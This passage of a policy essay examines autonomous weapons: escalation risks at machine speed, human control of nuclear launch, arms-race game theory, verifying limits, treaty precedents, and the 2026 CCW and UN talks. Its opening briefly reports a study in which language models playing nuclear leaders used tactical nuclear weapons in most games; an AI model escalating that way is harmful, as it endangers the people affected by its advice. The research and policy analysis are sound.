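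Newer simulations have mostly examined other dangers. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three large language models play leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games. That is a good reason not to let such a model advise a president unsupervised. But the models were playing leaders who had time to write out their reasoning, so the study offers almost no evidence about drones that react in half a second. The Atlantic Council's 2026 game focused on what undersea drones could do in a war over Taiwan, and much less on whether they would start one.

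Experts who took part in a tabletop game by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution gave more practical advice. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed aircraft and ships even if China refuses them, or accepts them and then cheats, Breaking Defense reported. The strait example suggests why this could work, since the false alarm does not become a battle if even one navy forbids its drones to fire on warning.

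### When the first shot hits a machine

Autonomous weapons could also make a crisis easier to survive. A fighter pilot who thinks an enemy aircraft is about to shoot has to decide at once whether to fire, because waiting may kill him. A commander who has sent a drone can let the enemy shoot and then find out whether the attack was deliberate, losing only the drone.

Governments seem to treat the loss of a machine differently from the loss of a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft that cost more than $100 million. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes but cancelled them, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and brought it down. The United States protested but did not retaliate. It would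 probably have responded more forcefully to either incident if an American crew had died.

Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He put national security professionals through crisis scenarios that were identical except that the enemy had shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players whose side had lost a drone were more restrained. Because only one feature varied, this is stronger evidence than a single game. The behavior of RAND's players was consistent with it, since the mood changed when people began to die.

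The drones in all these cases had human pilots, and people had time to decide how to respond. In the strait, the software decides within a second, before anyone can consider that nobody has died. The stabilising effect therefore depends on a rule that allows the machine not to return fire. Such a rule is easy to write for one surveillance drone. It is much harder to write for a navy whose main defence is fifty drones, because the navy could survive losing any one of them but not all of them in the same minute.

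An enemy who expects a restrained response may also shoot more often. Iran might not have fired at an aircraft with a crew. If rivals come to regard shooting down each other's machines as normal, there could be many more incidents, each less likely to cause a war. Whether that is safer overall depends on how many incidents there are and how often one kills somebody by mistake.

### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

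On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system called Oko showed American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than the five missiles on his screen, and ground radar did not confirm them. He was right: sunlight reflected off clouds had set off the false alarm.

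Petrov had minutes to decide, a second source of information and a sense of what a war would look like. The duty officer in the strait has none of these. Petrov's decision probably mattered less directly than the legend suggests, because his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch. The incident was also one of several Cold War false alarms. Altmann and Sauer mention another in which somebody accidentally fed a training tape into a warning system. In each case people checked again, which they had time to do because a ballistic missile took ten to thirty minutes to arrive.

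In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz warns that a future officer might trust the machine more than Stanislav Petrov did when he judged a Soviet missile warning to be false in 1983. Software that detects missile launches would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, since there is no large collection of real ones. If it was usually right, officers might stop questioning it. He also warns that officers might distrust a good program, and so lose the benefit of software that could recognise a false alarm faster than people can and give a president more time to think. He says there is not yet enough evidence to tell which effect would be larger.

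Several nuclear powers have promised that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about nuclear use. That year's American nuclear policy review similarly promised a "human in the loop". In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. India, which resists quick new rules for conventional weapons, told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that it supports the same principle, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

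The 2022 promise includes the actions that inform a decision, which should cover early warning, but the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. A president with six minutes to respond to a false warning from a machine would satisfy the statement even if nobody had checked the warning.

Russia has not joined the Western commitment. Under its published doctrine, the president decides on nuclear use, so it does not formally give the choice to a machine. But it inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Russia is also developing Poseidon,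 a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in theory wait for years off an enemy's coast. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it.

On 6 November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia both voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. They also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 166 votes to 5. The full assembly adopted the nuclear resolution on 1 December as *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons had the support of 163 states, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution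 on autonomous weapons*. Many governments willing to vote for limits on conventional weapons would not do the same for nuclear command, even though the nuclear powers' own promises about nuclear command are stronger.

The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which the five oldest nuclear powers belong, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In early December, 75 states at the first review conference of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons entirely under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted that meeting, ETV Bharat reported.

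### Why the principle stops at nuclear weapons

American delegates in Geneva rejected the words "human control" for conventional weapons in March 2026, although their government had accepted almost the same words for nuclear weapons in 2022. The difference makes some sense, because human control has a fairly clear meaning for a nuclear launch, which is a single decision that one leader might make once in a lifetime. Its meaning is less clear in conventional war, where an army makes thousands of attacks and nobody suggests that a president should approve each one.

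Nuclear powers also give up very little by making the promise. Leaders want to decide whether to start a nuclear war, and generals do not want nuclear weapons to act on their own. Horowitz argues that some fears about automated launch assume governments would give up control they have good reason to keep. By contrast, a ban on munitions that hunt for trucks would take away weapons armies expect to use.

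Time matters even more. A country with nuclear submarines hidden at sea can absorb an attack and still retaliate, so its leader does not have to answer a warning within minutes. This second-strike capability lets a president wait, much as an expendable drone lets a commander wait. Horowitz expects countries that are confident in their second strike to take fewer risks with AI, and thinks more vulnerable ones, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find automation tempting. Conventional forces seldom have an equivalent. A navy that loses all its drones in the first minute may have nothing left to retaliate with.

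Fast conventional weapons could also weaken the promise that a human will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer fear that swarms could attack nuclear missiles, antennas or submarines. Even if the attacker doubted that this would work, the other side might be nervous enough to prepare for early launch. Horowitz replies that a mobile missile launcher can drive away before a strike arrives, and that small undersea drones have too little power and too poor communications to follow a submarine reliably. His objections are good for now, at least for large countries with many submarines. But a leader who no longer believed them could adopt a plan that gave a human only seconds to decide, without breaking the promise.

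### What would settle the two claims

Researchers would have to compare similar governments with and without low-risk weapons to find out whether the weapons make leaders readier to fight. Counting a government's attacks before and after it buys drones would mislead, since governments often buy them because they already expect to fight. A fairer test could compare states that got armed drones with states that wanted them but were refused by an exporter for reasons unrelated to any coming conflict. The critics would have a strong case if the states with drones later made more attacks than the others and fought no fewer large wars. Defenders would be at least partly right if those states made more small attacks but launched fewer invasions. Records of leaders' discussions would also help, especially if they showed whether leaders had rejected a raid with soldiers before approving one with machines.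 However, most governments keep such records secret for decades.

Machine-speed escalation is easier to study because researchers can repeat the experiment. An article in War on the Rocks proposes wargames designed like scientific trials, in which teams would play the same game many times with one condition changed. The most useful condition to change would be whether the machines may fire on warning of an attack. If one in ten games escalated without that permission and one in five with it, researchers would need about 200 games of each kind to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference.

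Allies could test whether autonomous weapons would escalate a false alarm by connecting their real control software in a simulator. The American and British navies, for example, could simulate a million encounters between their drones, add false alarms such as a flash of sunlight, and count how often the drones fire missiles at a ship. A bad result between two friendly navies would be hard to ignore, but a good one would not prove that a real crisis with China or Russia was safe, because the navies could not include Chinese or Russian software.

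## Whether a limit could be agreed, checked and kept

The American and British navies could agree to restrain their drones because neither expects to fight the other. Rivals find this much harder, even when a limit would leave both better off. Each would need to know whether the other was complying, and would have to keep complying itself even in a war it might be losing.

### Why rivals build

Suppose two hostile states must each decide whether to build drones that hunt for their own targets. The table gives invented scores for how well one state does, depending on what both choose.

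| This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Build | 4 | 2 |

If the rival holds back, the state scores 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If the rival builds, it scores 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is better either way, and the rival faces the same choice, so both build and score 2, though both would have scored 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each state gains by breaking it.

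But building alone may be worth less than 4, because the new drones might start a war by accident or frighten the rival into attacking before more are built. If that risk cuts the score for building alone to 2.5, a state that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too and score 3. A state that expects its rival to build should still build. On these scores, a state does better on average by holding back only if its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, so two states that don't trust each other enough could end up in an arms race that neither wants.

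The danger of escalation at machine speed arises when both armies have autonomous weapons, so in the game it lowers the score for both building. If that score fell from 2 to 0.5, a state would prefer to hold back once its rival had built, but it would still rather be the only one to build. Each would then have a reason to build first, hoping the other would hold back. Evidence that these weapons are dangerous therefore doesn't always make a limit easier to agree. It helps most if it persuades generals that their own autonomous weapons would harm them even if the enemy had none.

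A treaty could also make cheating less attractive. With the original scores, suppose that a state caught cheating loses 2. If it has a 50% chance of being caught, it scores 3 on average, the same as if it had kept the treaty. If detection is more likely than that, it does better by keeping the treaty. No court has to impose the penalty, because if the rival finds out and builds too, the cheat's score falls from 4 to 2. But the rival has to find out early and catch up quickly. The chance of detection needed to cancel the gain from cheating depends on the penalty. It is 25% if the penalty is 4, and 100% if the penalty is 1.

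Real states have more than one rival. India watches China as well as Pakistan, and China watches the United States, so a limit between any two of them depends partly on a third. The game also leaves out governments that expect to win the race and so want no treaty.

### What an inspector could see

A limit on autonomy would be harder to check than a limit on missiles, because autonomy is mostly software. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted missiles and warheads. Missile silos also take a long time to build and show up in satellite photographs. But an inspector who took apart two drones might find the same camera, computer and warhead in each, even though one can only follow a vehicle that its pilot has marked and the other can search for vehicles by itself. Even if the inspector could read the software, the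 army could install a different version the next morning.

Governments are unlikely to let inspectors read a weapon's code. On the expert group's last day, Turkey said for the record that nobody should read the final report as requiring "the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Armies would guard the code as closely as their weapons' logs, because it could help an enemy fool the weapon.

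Two physicists who favour a ban, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, suggested a way round this in 2013. An army would record each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, and keep the recording secret. It would also compute a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the recording, and deposit it with an international body. If another state alleged that a machine had chosen the target of an attack, the army would hand over the recording of that attack alone, and inspectors would check that its hash matched the one deposited.

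This would stop an army from editing a recording after an accusation, but the army could still stage a false recording beforehand or deposit nothing for the attacks it wanted to hide. A loitering munition also destroys its own memory when it hits, and it can't send its recording home first if the enemy is jamming it, so the records would be poorest for the weapons that most need checking. Before launch, an army could at least deposit a hash of the mission file, which would include the target profile, search area and time limit.

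Other proposals would limit a weapon's design, its targets, or where and for how long armies may use it. Outsiders could check some of these limits much more easily than others.

| Rule | What outsiders could check | How an army could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| No software that searches for targets | Almost nothing from the hardware | Install the software after the inspection |
| A working link to an operator | Whether a wrecked drone has an antenna or a fibre | Fit the link and let the software choose anyway |
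| A short flight time | The size of the battery or fuel tank | Fit a bigger one before a war |
| No target profiles of people | Code from wrecks, and the pattern of deaths | Erase the code, or claim that the drone was attacking a vehicle |
| Limits on search area and duration | Mission files deposited before launch | Deposit false files, or none |

Physical limits are the easiest to check. A drone with a ten-minute battery cannot search for an hour, whatever its software. But a battery limit would also restrict drones with human pilots, so even armies with no interest in autonomy would resist it. A ban on targeting people is harder to check, but violations would still leave some evidence. If target-recognition code like that reported after the Zaporizhzhia strike included the outline of a person on foot, the army that launched the drone would have trouble explaining it.

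### Keeping a rule without inspectors

Supporters of a treaty can reply that armies obey many rules of war with little or no inspection. The CCW has no inspectors. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty report their own stockpiles each year and can ask one another for explanations, while campaigners publish an annual survey of who has laid mines. These checks catch most large-scale use, because journalists and doctors can find the mines and the people injured by them.

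A long campaign of autonomous attacks would also be hard to hide, though an army could probably hide a few. Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of leaving a wreck or a witness good enough to convince outsiders. After 14 attacks, the chance that at least one has done so passes 50%, the level at which cheating stopped being worthwhile in the game. If the chance is only 1% per attack, it takes 69 attacks.

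A state could hide a stockpile of banned weapons much more easily than it could hide their use. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons for years afterwards. A state could similarly develop software that searches for targets, test it on a range, and leave it switched off until a war. Its rival would find out when the fighting started, and the penalty would come when the cheating state cared least about its reputation. Without inspection, a ban on using autonomous weapons is therefore much more credible than a ban on having them.

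### Lasers, mines and cluster munitions

Blinding lasers are the most encouraging precedent, because states banned them in 1995 before armies had used them widely. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the Pentagon cancelled a laser it had been developing for soldiers' rifles. No army is known to have used such lasers on a large scale since.

However, armies gave up very little under the ban. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. They could also still shoot the people they might have blinded. The CCW's expert group characterizes autonomous weapons by what they can do, not by what they were designed for. States will find a test of capability harder to evade, but they are unlikely to ban everything it covers, because that includes many more weapons that armies want.

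Anti-personnel mines are a harder test, because armies valued them. The CCW's parties agreed detailed rules in 1996 but no ban. Canada then invited governments to write one outside the CCW, and 122 signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out. The treaty still had a large effect. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the United States hardly used any after 1991. But Russia has laid them across Ukraine on a vast scale, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply some to Ukraine.

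In 2008 governments banned cluster munitions in the same way, again without the largest producers. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and some lie unexploded until a farmer or a child picks them up. But the treaty permits a munition with fewer than ten small bombs if, among other conditions, each weighs more than four kilograms and can "detect and engage a single target object". The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, for instance, releases two that search for armoured vehicles as they fall. Governments that wanted to protect civilians evidently thought that a bomb that finds its own target could be an improvement. The exception is a better precedent for restricting what weapons may target than for banning autonomy altogether.

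Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and the withdrawals of Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states from the Mine Ban Treaty took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the mine treaty, which has no provision for suspension. The governments that left feared Russia, which had never joined either treaty. They had not caught another member cheating, so better inspection would not have kept them in. In the terms of the game, they were willing to hold back alone while they thought the danger was small, but not after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

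A limit on autonomous weapons could break down for the same reason, and faster. Finland had destroyed its mines and needs factories and time to replace them, whereas an army that had given up software that searches for targets could reinstall it in days. A state leaving the Mine Ban Treaty must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. States could copy these rules, but the notice would protect a rival less if a software update could restore the weapon.

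### Talks and votes since 2014

Diplomats first discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW at informal meetings in 2014. The treaty's 2016 review conference set up the expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the next review conference, in December 2021, states could not agree to negotiate. Human Rights Watch reported at the time that they told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures over ten days in 2022. In 2023 they gave it the more definite task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group met formally for 30 days on this over the following three years.

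Supporters of new rules also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, though its resolutions on the subject are not binding. All members vote first in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then in the full Assembly, usually in December.

| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
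| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | December vote to follow |

*Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) is the UN General Assembly's official record of the 2025 result in the full Assembly. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports that five states voted against in October 2026: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained. The United States had voted in favour in 2023 and 2024.

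Small changes in the totals mean little, because delegations miss votes. A forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, explains that the 2024 total reached 166 when Botswana, Grenada and three other states voted in favour in the full Assembly. It matters more that the majority held while its demands grew. After the first committee vote in 2023, Egypt said that an algorithm must not have full control of decisions to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The 2025 text asked the CCW's parties to complete the expert group's elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The 2026 resolution called for negotiations outright.

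Voting for a resolution in New York commits a state to little, though. By September 2026 only 76 states had said they were ready to move to negotiations in Geneva. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, about 55% of its members, which was still a record and slightly more than the 66 parties Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted in August. Votes against a resolution can also misrepresent a state's position. In December 2025 Britain and France opposed a resolution on human control over nuclear command systems, which passed by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Both had promised such control in 2022.

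### The text of 4 September 2026

The expert group's report is dated 4 September because the chair proposed that evening to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. Delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text in a speech the following week, according to a United Nations transcript. The text characterizes these weapons and affirms that humanitarian law applies to them. It requires control and human judgement to ensure that their use complies with the law that applies in armed conflict, and it specifies how people exercise both. It also lists ways to reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life, on the basis that people can understand how it will be used and what effects to expect.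 It ends with responsibility and accountability.

The word order may be deliberate. The December draft had "human judgement and control", but in the automatic transcripts the chair and Turkey both say "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgement. If that is the final wording, the American delegation could accept it without endorsing "human control", the phrase it rejected in March.

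Much of what the ICRC and many states wanted disappeared from the draft during the final week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on 3 September the chair presented a revised draft, from which he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" in it because that is treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties states already have. He suggested that delegations might return to the paragraph in later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted losing it.

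That draft still contained safeguards on reliability, which Armenia welcomed. Switzerland called it the "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward, and Brazil said that further dilution would be untenable. Yet both joined the consensus on a text with further cuts. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version no longer contains:

- references to the design and development of these weapons;
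- the reference to ethical considerations;
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability;
- international law other than humanitarian law.

Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States. The news site RBC-Ukraine reports that their delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

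The narrowing of the law may be incomplete, because the chair described the requirement for control and judgement as a way to comply with "international law applicable in armed conflict". According to a United Nations transcript, Panama had argued during the drafting that humanitarian law is not the only law that applies in war, and mentioned human rights law. A government could still use the chair's phrase to make that argument. Without traceability, though, investigators would find it harder to prove a breach of either kind of law, because they would struggle to establish how a weapon came to attack.

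The subjects in the chair's summary do not include ethics or dignity. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the chair's team had already separated legal duties from ethical ones in January. An indirect reference to morality may survive through the Martens clause, which is in the CCW's preamble. The chair said on 3 September that he had brought a paragraph into line with the preamble, but he did not say which part he meant. The claim that no machine should decide to kill therefore appears at most indirectly in the only text on which all these governments have agreed.

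Even that agreement is weak, because Turkey said it read every "must" in the text as referring to an existing duty, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Deciding by consensus favours governments in Turkey's position, because a state that is content without rules can wait, and those that want rules will usually accept a weak text over none.

### The conference in November

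Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to the review conference with a proposal to launch negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. They wanted a treaty within a year, RBC-Ukraine reports, citing The Guardian. Campaigners had also asked for a one-year mandate, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

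Russia's procedural objection took up the first day of the conference. Russia opposed letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, join the debate, and the conference could not adopt an agenda without its consent. After six hours of consultations, the president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, was still looking for a solution. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

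Russia had signalled the dispute in August at the expert group's opening session, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It let non-governmental organisations attend on condition that they did not politicise the work or accuse any state, and said this set no precedent for later CCW meetings.

The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that also relays The Guardian. States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. Thöni told reporters that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had stalled on purpose, while the Americans had looked for a statement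 everyone could accept.

The new mandate is more ambitious than earlier ones. In 2021 states agreed to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 to formulate "elements of an instrument", and in 2026 to elaborate the instrument itself. Thöni expects the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. The expert group may also recommend making the result a binding protocol. But a single state can still block the text, or accept it and block making it binding.

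Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that she also acknowledged the outcome could be viewed positively or negatively, and urged countries to begin work the following Monday. She was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from its usual review of how states carry out the CCW's existing rules.

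The ICRC told states to find a way to act on the call by 163 governments in New York. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, blamed diplomats, who he said are "very slow".

The CCW's history supports the pessimists. Its parties have not banned a kind of weapon since blinding lasers. They added a protocol in 2003, but it mainly deals with clearing up explosives after a war. The Guardian's statement, repeated by Antena 3, that they have adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years is slightly too harsh.

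### Leaving the CCW

After the failure of 2021, Human Rights Watch proposed an independent treaty like those on mines and cluster munitions. Its adviser Bonnie Docherty told The Guardian in November 2026 that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. The cluster munitions talks took about that long, from February 2007 to May 2008. Governments writing such a treaty can decide by vote, so Russia could not stop them. They could also restore the provisions on ethics, manufacturing and traceability.

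States that want a limit could also use the UN General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia has not. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017.

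A treaty without the main producers would have some practical value. Its members could not make or buy the weapons it banned, which would reduce the supply to police forces and armed groups, and their officers would have clear rules. It would do much less for people caught in a war between the United States and China, or for Ukrainians, because Russia would not have joined. It might also attract less public support than the mine ban did. Campaigners against mines had photographs of children who had lost legs, and everyone could see what had caused the injury, whereas a death caused by an autonomous drone looks the same as one caused by a piloted drone.

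A weaker text that includes the producers could restrain the armies most likely to use these weapons, but only if it contains a rule clear enough that others could tell when it was broken. Russia wants each government to choose its own form of control, which would rule that out. The September text has a similar weakness. Its characterization is useful because future negotiators won't have to start by arguing over what an autonomous weapon is. But as Turkey reads the rest, a state could sign the text without changing what it does.

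Major powers are most likely to accept precise rules when breaking them would bring little advantage and a lot of danger. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. They needed no inspectors because each captain could see what the other was doing. The United States and Russia, or the United States and China, might similarly agree that their drones at sea will never fire merely on warning of an attack. This rule would not restrict most autonomous weapons, and it would not satisfy the Pope or the ICRC. But it would prevent some of the accidents that worry governments on both sides, and I expect it would reduce the risk of war between major powers more than a strict treaty that none of them had joined.

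Governments can take more than one of these routes. The CCW's 1996 rules on mines bind the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, while most other countries also accept the full ban of 1997. States could adopt modest limits on autonomous weapons in the CCW and a stricter treaty outside it. But if the states that want stricter rules left the CCW talks now, the major powers could say that those states already had their treaty and stop negotiating. Those states have more influence while they stay and can credibly threaten to leave.

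If Russia or the United States blocks a binding protocol at the 2028 deadline, the other governments could take the draft to the General Assembly, as they did with the arms trade treaty. They would then find out how many of the 163 states that voted for negotiations are willing to accept the result.
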